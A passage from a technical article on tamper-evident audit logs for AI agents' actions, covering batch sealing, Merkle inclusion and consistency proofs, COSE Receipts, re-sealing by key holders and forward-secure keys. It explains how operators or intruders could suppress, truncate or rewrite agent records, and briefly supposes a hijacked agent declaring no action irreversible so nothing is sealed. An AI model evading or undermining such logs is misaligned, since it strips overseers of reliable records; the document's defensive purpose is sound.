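No root covers a batch's receipts until the company seals the batch. If the agent deletes the table at 10:02 and the company seals the batch at 10:30, the company has 28 minutes to drop r2, renumber and re-sign the two later receipts, and seal a batch of four. Every check on that batch will succeed. Even after the recorder computes the root, the company can seal the batch again until the root reaches someone outside its control. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that an operator can delay sending the root, so someone outside has to check that roots arrive on time.

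Smaller batches shorten the window but mean more roots to sign, send and keep. The main expense is usually anchoring, which means placing a root where the operator cannot change it. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated this cost for 100,000 events at one per second. On a low-cost network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, batches of 10 leave a 10-second window and cost about $23 in total, while batches of 1,000 leave a window of about 17 minutes and cost about $0.23. On Ethereum itself, the same batches cost roughly $69,000 and $690. On the low-cost network, saving money is a poor reason to accept the 17-minute window.

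A fixed batch size works badly for agents whose activity comes in bursts. With a batch size of 100, the batch containing the five-receipt run would stay open until the agent had taken another 95 actions, perhaps the next morning. The recorder should also seal a batch after a set time, and immediately after an irreversible action such as r2. The agent can't be allowed to decide which actions qualify, since a hijacked agent could say that none do.

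Sealing more often shortens the window in which records can be suppressed but never removes it. Racioppi describes suppression before anchoring as an "honest limitation" of Mandato and suggests shorter intervals or a second signer. The design does not yet specify how to set the interval when the operator wants to suppress records, and it has no measurements yet.

Certificate Transparency handles the delay by having the log return a signed timestamp as soon as someone submits a certificate. The timestamp commits the log to adding the certificate within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay. If the certificate is not in the tree by then, the submitter has signed proof that the log broke its promise. An agent's operator could do the same by sending the customer each receipt as soon as the recorder signs it. Even if the customer never received r2, a later receipt would help. If the email recorded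 in r3 reached the customer with a copy of its receipt, the link inside r3 would commit the company to r2, whether or not the batch was sealed.

### What happens to an open batch after a crash

If the recorder crashes, sealed batches still have their roots, but the open batch has none. If the recorder keeps receipts only in memory until it seals a batch, it also loses every receipt in the open batch. *Leveraging Blockchain for Immutable Logging and Querying Across Multiple Sites* (2020) describes software built for a competition that required crash resistance. The software loaded log entries onto a blockchain in batches, which made them faster to retrieve, but a crash would have lost everything in the buffer. The software therefore stored every entry twice, once on its own and once in a batch, and used the single entries to repair the batched copy after a crash.

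Some systems deliberately go back to the last sealed state. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes a design for cloud applications in which an operation takes effect only when the system publishes a new sealed root. This is sensible for data that software can roll back, but it would be a mistake for an agent's log, because the table stays deleted even if the log returns to its state before r2.

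The recorder should therefore write each receipt to disk as soon as it signs it. After a restart, it can check the signatures and links of the leftover receipts, set aside a half-written last line, add a receipt that notes the interruption, and seal the batch. *Traceable World State* (2026), a logging framework for robots, excludes recovery from an interrupted final write from the scope of its first version.

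The recorder also has to avoid sealing the same batch twice. Suppose it sends out the root of batch 7 and crashes before saving a note of this. If it then adds the interruption receipt to batch 7 and seals it again, the batch has two different roots. Under Bindschaedler and colleagues' rules, the earlier root counts and the later one is evidence of misbehaviour, even if the company was honest. To prevent this, the recorder can save the finished root before sending it and put anything new into batch 8.

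The company could also cut the power just after r2 and report the receipt as lost in a crash. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) shows that if no key information is trustworthy after a crash, nobody can distinguish an accident from a crash that an attacker caused to hide the latest entries. Frequent sealing limits how many receipts can disappear this way, but the most recent ones remain exposed.

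### What the tree adds to a hash chain

A plain hash chain can detect the same edits as a tree if an outsider holds its newest hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation service for agents, uses only a chain. It gives operators the newest hash so they can put it in locked storage or a public log.

A tree can prove one receipt without the others. In a chain, the customer needs r3 and r4 in full to check r2 against the last hash, because each link is the hash of a whole receipt. Checking an early receipt in a log of a million 500-byte receipts would take about 500 megabytes of data, much of it about other customers. An inclusion proof is the list of hashes that connects one receipt to the root of a tree. With a million leaves, it contains at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Proofs stay small in much larger logs too. *Right to History* (2026), which applies the growing tree to agent actions, cites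 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events.

The tree adds no protection if the company can recompute the root without anyone noticing. After editing r2 and re-signing the receipts that follow, the company needs only six new hashes to produce a valid tree for the false version. NovaFabric's timing suggests that computing a new root for a million receipts takes little more than a second, plus the time for new signatures. Farley points out that storing a signed count and final hash beside the receipts doesn't help either, because whoever deletes the receipts can also delete the count and hash.

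## How a verifier checks a receipt and the growth of the log

The customer who lost the table asks the company for r2 and for proof that it is in the log. The company replies with the receipt, its position in the log (2, because positions start at 0) and an inclusion proof of three hashes. The customer can use these to calculate a root. A company that had altered r2 could also have rebuilt the tree, so the customer needs to compare the result with a root from another source.

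In this example, the company keeps one growing tree and signed a checkpoint after r2, when the log had three entries, and another after r4, when it had five.

### The full procedure

A full check has eight steps:

1. Get the recorder's public key, the public key for checkpoints and the five-entry checkpoint from a source other than the company's reply. The customer may have saved the keys when the contract began, and an outside witness may hold the checkpoint.
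2. Check the signature on r2 with the recorder's key.
3. Hash r2 to get its leaf, h2 = H(0x00 || r2).
4. Check that r2's position is lower than the number of entries. Then combine h2 with the hashes in the inclusion proof, one at a time, to get a root.
5. Compare this root with the one in the checkpoint. The two must be identical.
6. Check the signature on the checkpoint, and confirm that it covers the number of entries used in step 4. The checkpoint's time should be later than the time in r2.
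7. Use a consistency proof to check the five-entry checkpoint against any earlier one the customer holds, here the one with three entries. If two checkpoints have the same number of entries, their roots must be identical and no proof is necessary.
8. Check the sequence numbers and links. r2 should have number 2, and if the customer also has r3, it should contain the hash of r2.

In a log that several agents share, r2 might be at position 48,211. Its sequence number would then differ from its position, and the customer would need the links to place it among the run's other receipts.

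The maximum acceptable age of a receipt depends on its use. Farley suggests a default limit of 24 hours when someone presents a receipt as a current authorisation. For audits of old records, Farley advises against any limit, because the verifier would reject every receipt older than the limit.

An auditor who receives all five receipts does not need an inclusion proof. Laurie and colleagues give a procedure in which the auditor instead hashes the entries in order, joins the hashes as each block fills up, and compares the final hash with the checkpoint's root.

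### The inclusion proof for r2

An inclusion proof lists the hashes that the verifier needs but cannot calculate from the receipt. To produce one for r2, the company splits the list of receipts as it did when it built the tree, and at each split it records the root of the part without r2. The five receipts split into r0–r3 and r4, so the company records h4. The first four split into two pairs, so it records h01, the hash of h0 and h1. The remaining pair splits into r2 and r3, so it records h3. The proof lists these hashes from the bottom of the tree to the top: h3, h01, h4.

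The customer starts from r2 and works upwards:

```
h2    = H(0x00 || r2)              from the receipt
h23   = H(0x01 || h2    || h3)     uses h3
h0123 = H(0x01 || h01   || h23)    uses h01
root  = H(0x01 || h0123 || h4)     uses h4
```

If the company had changed r2 after signing the checkpoint, h2 and the final root would both be different. To hide the change, the company would have to find other values for the three hashes that still produce the original root, which would require a hash collision. The customer never sees the other four receipts.

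The proofs for the five receipts are:

| Receipt | Inclusion proof |
|---|---|
| r0 | h1, h23, h4 |
| r1 | h0, h23, h4 |
| r2 | h3, h01, h4 |
| r3 | h2, h01, h4 |
| r4 | h0123 |

r4 needs only one hash because h4 moves up the tree unchanged until it meets h0123 just below the root:

```
h4    = H(0x00 || r4)
root  = H(0x01 || h0123 || h4)
```

The verifier must combine each pair of hashes in the right order, but the proof doesn't mark which hash goes on the left. The verifier works this out from the entry's position and the number of entries. At each level, a node in an odd position has its partner on the left. A node in an even position has its partner on the right, unless it is the last node at that level, in which case it has no partner and moves up a level. The verifier halves the position, rounding down, each time it goes up.

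Code written for a padded tree skips the rule about missing partners. It writes r4's position in binary, 100, and reads the digits from the right. Each 0 means a partner on the right and the 1 means a partner on the left, so the code requires three hashes. If the proof contains only one, the code either rejects it for its length or calculates H(0x01 || h4 || h0123), which has the two hashes in the wrong order.

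The same code gives the correct answer for r0, r1, r2 and r3. A programmer who tested it only on r2 would miss the fault, which would later make the newest receipt look altered. Farley publishes a test suite alongside the draft, and its minimum set includes a tree whose number of leaves is not a power of two, such as five.

Even specialists have made mistakes in this calculation. The original Certificate Transparency standard lacked step-by-step procedures for verifying proofs. Eijdenberg, a Google engineer, posted code and algorithms for this, then reported errors in them in a mailing-list thread about the revised standard (*Verifying inclusion proof*, 2015). The corrected versions went into the next draft, and Eijdenberg also wrote a program to test them. For agent logs, using an established library is safer than writing new code.

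### The consistency proof from three receipts to five

An inclusion proof concerns one receipt and one root. To check whether the company has rewritten the log between two checkpoints, the customer needs a consistency proof. If the customer saved the three-entry checkpoint on the day of the incident and receives the five-entry one a month later, the company must show that the first three entries are the same in both.

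The proof contains four hashes: h2, h3, h01 and h4. The customer first uses two of them to rebuild the old root:

```
root of 3 = H(0x01 || h01 || h2)
```

Then the customer uses all four to rebuild the new one:

```
h23       = H(0x01 || h2    || h3)
h0123     = H(0x01 || h01   || h23)
root of 5 = H(0x01 || h0123 || h4)
```

Both results must match the roots in the signed checkpoints. The proof works because both calculations use h01 and h2, which together cover the first three receipts. If the company replaced r2 between the two checkpoints, no single value of h2 would produce both roots, because the old root depends on the original r2 and the new root on its replacement.

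The proof can be much shorter if the number of entries in the older log was a power of two. If the company had signed a checkpoint after r3, the old root would have been h0123, which is also a node in the new tree. The consistency proof would then contain only h4. The customer would have to combine h4 with the old root from their own records, because the proof would not include the hashes needed to rebuild that root.

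For five receipts, a consistency proof saves almost nothing, since the company could send all five leaf hashes instead. The savings come with larger logs, because doubling the log adds at most one hash to either kind of proof. Laurie and colleagues put the maximum for a consistency proof at ⌈log<sub>2</sub> n⌉ + 1 hashes for a log of n entries, one more than for an inclusion proof. With 32-byte hashes this gives:

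| Entries in the log | Largest inclusion proof | Largest consistency proof |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 hashes, 96 bytes | 4 hashes, 128 bytes |
| 10,000 | 14 hashes, 448 bytes | 15 hashes, 480 bytes |
| 1,000,000 | 20 hashes, 640 bytes | 21 hashes, 672 bytes |
| 80,000,000 | 27 hashes, 864 bytes | 28 hashes, 896 bytes |

The figure of 448 bytes agrees with the size that *Right to History* reports for its agent log at 10,000 entries.

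### Where the two proofs come from

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes both kinds of proof, calling them membership proofs and incremental proofs. Proving that an entry lies under a root was already a familiar use of Merkle trees. The paper added an efficient way to prove that two different roots commit to the same past entries. Certificate Transparency adopted nearly the same tree, with a different rule for trees that are not full.

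Crosby and Wallach assumed that nobody trusts the owner of the log, who signs a new root whenever the log grows. Each root commits the owner to a complete history, but the owner could sign two roots with conflicting histories. In earlier logs based on hash chains, an auditor had to examine every event between two checkpoints to confirm that the checkpoints agreed. Logs based on skip lists, which are linked lists with shortcuts, made individual events quick to find, but an auditor still had to scan the whole log to confirm that it was consistent.

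They wanted to guarantee that if a valid consistency proof connects two roots, and each root has a valid inclusion proof for an entry at the same position *i* within the older log's range, then the two entries are identical. In the running example, once the customer has checked the consistency proof from three entries to five, the company cannot prove one version of r2 under the old root and another under the new one.

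The prototype needed about 3 kilobytes of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million events, while a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. The 3-kilobyte proof is larger than the 864 bytes in the table above, so the prototype probably sent more than bare SHA-256 hashes. The prototype added 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 with the signing done elsewhere. The log in *Right to History*, which also checks each action against the agent's permissions and budget, handles about 400 actions per second, which is still ample for a support agent.

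These proofs detect tampering only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that a log owner who knows that nobody will audit a new entry can change it without being detected. Their design therefore requires whoever submits an event to pass the resulting checkpoint to auditors immediately, and it assumes that at least one auditor is honest.

### COSE Receipts and SCITT

In June 2026 the IETF published two standards for packaging and issuing these proofs. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026; RFC 9942) defines the format. It is a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026; RFC 9943), also on the standards track, describes the services that issue the proofs. The architecture is usually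 known as SCITT. RFC 9162, the version of Certificate Transparency that defines the proofs themselves, is still classed as experimental.

These standards use the word "receipt" differently. In SCITT, the company's signed record of the deletion is a Signed Statement. The company submits it to a transparency service, which maintains the Merkle tree. The service checks the company's signature, adds the statement to the log and returns a COSE Receipt, which is a signed proof that the statement is in the log. A statement with its COSE Receipt attached is called a Transparent Statement.

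A COSE Receipt for r2 would have these parts:

| Part | Contents | Covered by the signature |
|---|---|---|
| Protected header | signature algorithm, type of tree | yes |
| Unprotected header | 5 entries, position 2, the hashes h3, h01 and h4 | no |
| Payload | the root, normally left out | yes |
| Signature | the service's signature | – |

The receipt omits the root so that the verifier has to calculate it from r2 and the proof before checking the signature. This prevents a programmer from accidentally checking the signature on one root and the proof against another. COSE Receipts can also carry consistency proofs, in which case the signature covers the newer root.

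Anyone who receives a proof in this format learns the size of the log. Steele and colleagues give the example of a log that contains only breach notices, where the proof for one notice reveals how many came before it. A customer could similarly learn roughly how many actions a company's agents had taken.

SCITT requires services to supply inclusion proofs but makes consistency proofs optional. It also requires that authorised auditors be able to replay the log and check every registration. This would reveal a rewritten history, but it takes much more work than checking a consistency proof. A company choosing a service for its agents' receipts should therefore ask whether the service offers consistency proofs.

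The order of entries in a SCITT log may also differ from the order in which the company signed them, unless the service's published rules require the two to match. The customer therefore can't rely on log positions alone to tell whether the agent deleted the table before it sent the email. The sequence numbers and links inside the company's own receipts are better evidence of the order, though how good they are depends on how the recorder handles slow actions.

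A company can register r2 with several services and attach a COSE Receipt from each, so the customer needs to trust only one of the services. Birkholz and colleagues also allow the customer to check that service's COSE Receipt and skip the company's signature on r2, which means relying on the service to have checked it. Skipping the signature is a poor choice in a dispute, because the signature is what ties the company to the statement.

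SCITT was written with software supply chains in mind, and its standard examples are component lists and security reports. Toraman's draft adapts it to agent actions but has no official standing. The interface that programs use to communicate with a service was also unfinished in May 2026, when Birkholz, Geater and Delignat-Lavaud (2026) published version 10 of their Internet-Draft, *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT) Reference APIs*.

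### Mistakes that let a false log pass

A verifier can do every calculation correctly and still accept a false log. The most serious mistake is to take the key or the root from the material being checked. Suppose the company changes r2 to describe a query, signs the later receipts again, rebuilds the tree and signs a new checkpoint. If it sends all of this to the customer in one file, the signatures, the inclusion proof and the links will all be valid, but they will show only that the file is consistent with itself.

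Software can make this mistake harder to overlook. Farley recommends that a verifier report where it found the public key, so users can distinguish a key fetched from a website from one installed in advance. During a transition, Farley permits an option to accept keys enclosed with the receipt, but this option must be off by default and produce a visible warning.

Programmers can also make the mistake of accepting a leaf hash from the company. The company could send the original h2 with an altered copy of r2. A verifier that started from the supplied hash would reach the correct root while displaying the false text. The verifier must calculate the leaf hash from the same bytes that the customer reads.

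If the number of entries is not signed, the company can sometimes misstate it without invalidating a proof. The one-hash proof for r4, which is entry 4 in a log of five, also works if the company claims that r4 is entry 1 in a log of two, because the calculation uses the same hash and gives the same root. The company could therefore claim that only one action came before the agent closed the ticket. Similarly, the three-hash proof for r2 works with any claimed count from five to eight.

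A signed count of five lets a verifier detect the false claim about r4, because an entry at position 1 would then need three hashes. Certificate Transparency's tree heads include such a count, along with the time and the root. A COSE Receipt puts the count in its unprotected header, which the signature does not cover. A customer who has only a COSE Receipt should therefore treat the count as the sender's claim and compare it with the receipt's sequence number or a separate signed checkpoint.

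Many verifiers may check single receipts without ever checking consistency, because the first check seems sufficient. Suppose the company alters r2 after the customer has saved the three-entry checkpoint, then gives an outside witness a five-entry checkpoint for the altered log. The false r2 has a valid inclusion proof under the new root. Getting the checkpoint from the witness does not help, because the witness has honestly kept what it received. The customer can detect the change only by asking for a consistency proof between the saved checkpoint and the new one, which the company cannot produce. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) describes clients that remember an earlier state of the log and demand proof that the current one extends it.

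A consistency proof shows that nobody removed or reordered the entries covered by the earlier checkpoint. If the recorder never wrote r2, or the company dropped it before signing the first checkpoint, every later consistency proof will still succeed. A blog post by PunkGo, the project behind *Right to History*, therefore overstates what these proofs can do when it presents them as a way to show that an audit trail is complete.

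### What each result allows the customer to conclude

The result of the whole procedure is valid, altered or "cannot tell".

If all eight steps succeed, the customer can conclude that a holder of the recorder's key signed exactly this version of r2, that the five-entry checkpoint commits the company to it, and that the first three entries are the same as in the older checkpoint. The recorder could still have written a false entry, so the agent may not have deleted the table. The company could also have shown someone else a different log. Laurie and colleagues warn that Certificate Transparency's checks cannot rule this out by themselves.

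Tampering is only one possible reason for a failed check. The company may have changed its key, sent the wrong proof or exported r2 with different spacing. The customer's software may follow another version of the receipt format or assume that the tree is padded. Before accusing the company, the customer should ask for the original bytes and a new proof, and check them with a second program.

Some findings are much harder for the company to explain innocently. The clearest is a pair of validly signed checkpoints with the same number of entries but different roots. Another is two different receipts with valid inclusion proofs for position 2, one under the three-entry root and the other under the five-entry root. The customer can give this evidence to a court or an insurer, who can repeat the calculations without trusting the customer. A failed consistency proof is weaker evidence because the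 company may have sent the wrong hashes, but that explanation becomes hard to believe if the company still cannot produce a valid proof after several requests.

A verifier should report "cannot tell" when the customer lacks a trustworthy key, an independent checkpoint or a proof, and that result must not count as a pass. Farley applies the same principle to a chain of receipts: without an outside commitment to the chain's length and final hash, a verifier must not call it complete and should report only that it checked integrity.

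If the company had given the customer a signed promise to include r2 by a deadline, as Certificate Transparency logs do for certificates, its later failure to supply a proof would be evidence against it. Without such a promise, the customer can only decline to rely on the receipt. Birkholz and colleagues recommend not relying on any statement that lacks a COSE Receipt from a service the customer trusts.

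The two new standards differ on how much detail software should return. Steele and colleagues recommend a single true-or-false answer, to reduce the risk that a program relies on a valid signature even though the consistency proof failed. Birkholz and colleagues allow software to report separately on the signature, the validity dates and the inclusion proof. For agent logs, the verifier should return one overall verdict and the reason for it, because "false" alone would not distinguish a forged receipt from a missing key. For a customer who wants to keep the result, Farley recommends a separate report that identifies the receipt by its hash and carries the verifier's signature. Adding the result to r2 would invalidate the company's signature.

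## Which alterations the checks detect

If an intruder can write to the company's log file but has no signing key, the altered log will fail most of the checks. The company has the key, so it can make almost any altered log pass unless somebody else already holds a root or a receipt. The table covers both cases for each kind of alteration. As before, the company signed checkpoints at three entries and at five.

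| Act | Without the key: what fails | With the key: what the verifier must already hold |
|---|---|---|
| Edit r2 to describe a query | signature on r2, link in r3, signed root | the original r2, or a root that covers it |
| Delete r2 | link in r3, sequence numbers, signed root | the original r2, or a root that covers it |
| Insert an approval between r1 and r2 | signature on the approval, link in r2, signed root | the original r2, or a root that covers it |
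| Reorder r2 and r3 | links, sequence numbers, signed root | the original r2, or a root that covers it |
| Cut off the end after r2 | nothing, if the three-entry checkpoint stays | r3, r4 or the five-entry checkpoint |
| Replace the whole log | every signature | any receipt or root from the original log |
| Show a split view | signatures on the receipts that differ | a checkpoint that somebody else received |

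The first four acts each break several checks, so tampering that passes one check can still fail another. For example, an intruder without the key could copy a genuine signed approval from another run and insert it before r2. Its signature would verify, but its sequence number and link would be wrong, and r2 would still contain the hash of r1.

The type of failure also helps an investigator work out what changed. The verifier in *aiAuthZ* reports the first break it finds and identifies it as a gap in the numbering, a wrong link or a changed row. A wrong root shows only that something in the batch changed. To find out what, the customer needs the original leaf hashes. If those hashes still produce the trusted root, the customer can hash each receipt and look for the one that doesn't match its original hash.

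Cutting off the end is different because the remaining log is genuine. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, notes that every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. In the example, an intruder could delete r3, r4 and the five-entry checkpoint, leaving three genuine receipts and a genuine checkpoint for them. The log would no longer show the email, and every check would succeed. Cutting after r1 would work less well, because the company never signed a checkpoint for two entries, so a careful verifier would report "cannot tell".

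A verifier can detect that a log has been shortened only if it has a record of the log's earlier length. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) describes a log for agents that work in a loop, where each checkpoint authenticates the number of entries as well as their hash. If the log has fewer entries than the number in a checkpoint the verifier has kept, the comparison fails. This comparison can't detect the removal of entries added after the last checkpoint, so the design makes a checkpoint on every pass through the loop.

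If an attacker replaces the whole log, no part of the original remains to check the new version against. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by language models, therefore periodically signs the newest hash or stores it with a separate trusted service. It suggests doing this after every privileged action when the risk is high.

In a split view, the company shows the customer and the insurer different versions of the log, and each version can pass every check by itself. To detect this, the customer and the insurer have to compare their checkpoints, or check both against a root that the company stored outside its control.

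### The Agent Flight Recorder tests

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much each layer of protection adds. They built five versions of their recorder, each with one more layer than the last:

1. a plain JSON log;
2. a structured event format in deterministic CBOR;
3. a SHA-256 hash chain;
4. Merkle trees over batches of 100 events;
5. anchoring of the roots on a public blockchain.

A program simulated an agent that made 10,000 tool calls of eight types, including shell commands, database queries and approvals. About 15% of the calls ran at the same time as others. The researchers then tampered with the log at ten positions, eight spread evenly through it and two at the last two events. They included the last two because an event near the end has few successors whose links could expose a change.

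| | Plain log | + Event format | + Hash chain | + Merkle batches | + Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits detected | 0% | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletions detected | 0% | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorderings detected | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forks detected | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Median time per event | 20.3 µs | 6.0 µs | 48.2 µs | 48.8 µs | 47.6 µs |
| 99th-percentile time | 0.03 ms | 0.01 ms | 0.08 ms | 4.1 ms | 30 ms |
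| Storage per event | 272 bytes | 476 bytes | 477 bytes | 512 bytes | 512 bytes |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions at one position in ten, the final event, because there is no later link to break. Reordering events always breaks a link, even at the end of the log, because the event moved earlier now follows the wrong predecessor.

The 90% figure depends on which positions were attacked. The chain left only the final event unprotected, one in 10,000, so attacks at random positions would have given a detection rate of 99.99%. An attacker who wanted to hide the latest action would have succeeded every time. The design, as described, does not sign individual events. Signatures would have revealed the edit to the final event if the attacker had no signing key, but they would not have revealed its deletion.

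Merkle batching detected the missed alterations because the recorder had stored the hash of every event when it sealed the batch. A changed event no longer matched its stored hash, and a deleted event left a hash with no event. This worked for the final event partly because the 10,000 events divided evenly into batches of 100, so the last batch was full and sealed. In a log of 10,050 events, the last 50 would normally still be in an open batch, protected only by the chain. Real incidents often end in an open batch because people tend to stop an agent after it does something alarming.

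To test forks, the researchers recorded one branch and anchored its roots, then used a second recorder to produce a different continuation of the same log. The fork's batch roots differed from the anchored ones at all ten positions. Without the anchored roots, both branches looked equally valid. The test shows that detecting a fork requires a root the attacker cannot alter, but not that the root has to be on a blockchain. The study compared blockchain anchoring with timestamp authorities and other alternatives only in theory.

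None of the five versions raised a false alarm. False alarms are easier to avoid in an experiment, where one program writes and checks all the data, than over years of software updates. The documentation for *waxseal*, an open-source logging library for agents, describes a production system whose developers added fields to the hashed data without recording a new format version. Every older row then failed verification. To avoid this, the library labels each row with a fingerprint of its format and reports rows in an unknown format as unverifiable, not as tampered with.

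### What the protection costs

The complete recorder took a median of about 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for plain logging. That 28-microsecond difference understates the time added by the cryptography, because the new event format was faster than Python's JSON library and took only 6 microseconds by itself. The hash chain accounts for nearly all of the remaining 42. Even the full 48 microseconds is negligible next to a database query or a call to a language model.

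Every hundredth event takes much longer because the recorder has to build the tree and, in the full version, prepare and sign a blockchain transaction. This takes 30 milliseconds, not counting the time to send the transaction. A production system could do the work in the background, but the open batch would then stay exposed to tampering slightly longer.

The full version stored 512 bytes per event, against 272 for the plain log. Most of the increase came from describing each action in more detail, not from the hashes. The researchers also replayed five real runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, with 38 events in total. The full recorder added about 14 microseconds to a baseline of 2.4 microseconds. The sample is tiny, but it gives no reason to think real events take longer to protect than simulated ones.

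Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100, as in these tests, would cost about $2.30 on the low-cost network and about $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The researchers measured the computation each anchor required in 100 transactions on a test network, then multiplied it by assumed fees and an assumed price of $2,500 for one unit of Ethereum's currency. The 3,000-fold difference in cost comes from the assumed fees. Actual costs will vary with the market, but the cheaper network would remain affordable even if its fees rose a hundredfold.

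### What a detection rate of 100% means

In the tests of edits, deletions and reorderings, the attacker changed an event but not the hashes the recorder had stored for its batch. Those hashes were part of the same log system, so someone with full control of the machine could have replaced them too, along with every later link and the root. The 100% in the Merkle column therefore applies to an attacker who changes the records without updating the hashes, links and root to match.

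The fork test better shows what a thorough attacker could do, because the second recorder computed all its own hashes correctly. The version with Merkle trees but no anchoring detected none of the forks. The study did not test insertion or the replacement of a whole log, but a replacement would look to the verifier like a fork that began before the first event.

Other tests of agent logs report similar detection rates under similar limits. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes 500 attacks on ten-entry logs and reports that the verifier detected all of them. The logs used a keyed hash. In the most sophisticated attack, the attacker forged the first entry and repaired the link in the second, but could not produce a valid hash for the forged entry without the key. All the deletions removed an entry from the middle of the log. Removing the last entry would have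 left a valid nine-entry log.

Running 500 trials makes such a result look more statistical than it is. A keyed hash either rejects a certain kind of forgery or it doesn't, so repeating the same test adds almost no information. *NovaFabric* handles this better by reporting counts without a confidence interval and claiming nothing about untested kinds of tampering. Its verifier rejected all three alterations in its tests: a changed field, a missing seal and an altered timestamp.

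In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) tested forgery and deletion in a system that assigns responsibility when several agents cause an accident. Each agent signs its messages, and a recorder seals them in Merkle batches. The machine vendor, operator, insurer and regulator all hold the batch roots. Every forged message failed verification, and the system's findings about blame did not change. The guarantees assume that nobody steals a key and, for deletions, that the batch was already sealed. An insider who signs a harmful command with their own valid key passes the integrity checks by design, because the system then aims to hold that insider responsible.

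These results show that the programs apply their checks correctly, which matters because verifiers often contain mistakes. They don't measure how often a log would expose tampering in practice, which depends mainly on whether the person tampering holds the key and whether anyone else holds a root.

### How a key holder re-seals the log

Suppose that the company wants r2 to say that the agent only queried the table. It has the signing keys and the complete file, so it can work forward from r2:

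```
r2'          new text, signed with the recorder's key
r3'          text of r3, with the hash of r2' as its link, signed again
r4'          text of r4, with the hash of r3' as its link, signed again
root'        recomputed from r0, r1, r2', r3' and r4'
checkpoints  signed again for three entries and for five, with the old times
```

Help Net Security calls this re-sealing. Every signature, link and proof drawn from the new file will verify.

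No verifier that has only the file and the public keys can distinguish the re-sealed file from an honest one. Ed25519 always gives the same signature for the same key and message, so the re-sealed file is byte for byte what an honest recorder would have written if the agent had run a query. Keeping the private key in a tamper-resistant device does not help if the company can still ask the device to sign again.

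Developers of these systems mostly acknowledge that the checks can miss falsification by someone with privileged access. *BioFirewall* says its chain detects accidental corruption and tampering by people without special access, but not a rewrite by someone who controls both the log and the verifier. *NovaFabric* says a holder of the signing key can produce a false record with a valid signature, which no later check will detect.

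If the customer saved the original three-entry checkpoint, the re-sealed log will not match it. A checkpoint saved after r1 would not help, since r0 and r1 are the same in both versions. The customer can use a saved root to detect changes only to the entries logged before it, so the company could still rewrite any later entries without failing that check.

### Before and after a compromise

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, showed how to protect log entries made before an intruder takes over the recorder partway through a run. The intruder cannot read those entries, or change or destroy them without detection.

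*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, an earlier conference version of the work, explains that the scheme does not protect entries logged after a compromise. If an intruder takes over the company's recorder just after r2 is logged, the customer may still be able to rely on r0, r1 and r2. The later records of the email and the closed ticket could be invented, even if their signatures and links are valid.

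The intruder can still erase the whole disk, and a verifier will notice only if the machine is supposed to report to someone eventually. The conference version mentions that Cliff Stoll, who tracked a computer intruder in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer so that an intruder could not delete the record.

The problem mostly disappears if the recorder can send each entry to a trusted machine immediately after writing it. Schneier and Kelsey designed their method for machines without a reliable enough connection to do this, such as electronic wallets that contact a bank occasionally. A support agent in a data centre usually has a good connection, so sending every receipt or root elsewhere is simpler. Their method is still useful for entries written between transmissions.

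### Keys that change after every entry

The method relies on a key that the recorder replaces after each entry and then erases. The recorder uses it to compute a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only someone with the same secret key can produce or check. Before the run, the recorder and a trusted verifier on another machine share a starting key, A<sub>0</sub>. Let y<sub>j</sub> be a running hash of all the entries up to r<sub>j</sub>. Leaving out the encryption, the recorder does this:

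```
r0:   tag0 = MAC(A0, y0)     A1 = H(A0)     erase A0
r1:   tag1 = MAC(A1, y1)     A2 = H(A1)     erase A1
r2:   tag2 = MAC(A2, y2)     A3 = H(A2)     erase A2
```

An intruder who arrives now finds A<sub>3</sub>. To change r2, the intruder needs a new tag2, and therefore A<sub>2</sub>. Recovering A<sub>2</sub> from A<sub>3</sub> would require reversing the hash function, which is infeasible. The intruder can still compute A<sub>4</sub> from A<sub>3</sub>, and so can forge r3 and r4. The verifier has A<sub>0</sub>, can derive every later key, and will find that any altered version of r2 has the wrong tag. Cryptographers call a scheme with this property forward-secure. If a single key had signed every record, the intruder could have re-signed r0, r1 and r2 as well.

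Checking an entry takes more work than with a fixed key. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) points out that the verifier must first derive all the earlier keys, which takes a million hashes for the millionth entry. Some newer schemes let a verifier with an extra secret derive the key it needs without computing the earlier ones.

The tags alone do not reveal that the end of a log has been cut off. The intruder could delete r2 and its tag, and the tags on r0 and r1 would still be valid. But the intruder could not replace r2, because that also requires A<sub>2</sub>. Schneier and Kelsey therefore have the recorder write a closing entry. The intruder can't forge this entry at an earlier position, so a shortened log lacks a valid one, but so does an untampered log that ended in a crash.

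Another remedy is to keep a single tag for the whole log. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* describes a version in which each new tag also covers the previous one, which the recorder then deletes. After r2 is recorded, no remaining tag matches a log ending at r1. However, a failed check doesn't identify the altered entry. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches by saving some intermediate tags in encrypted form. An earlier system stored its tags unencrypted beside the entries, so an attacker could delete recent entries and put back an old tag.

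### Where evolving keys stop helping

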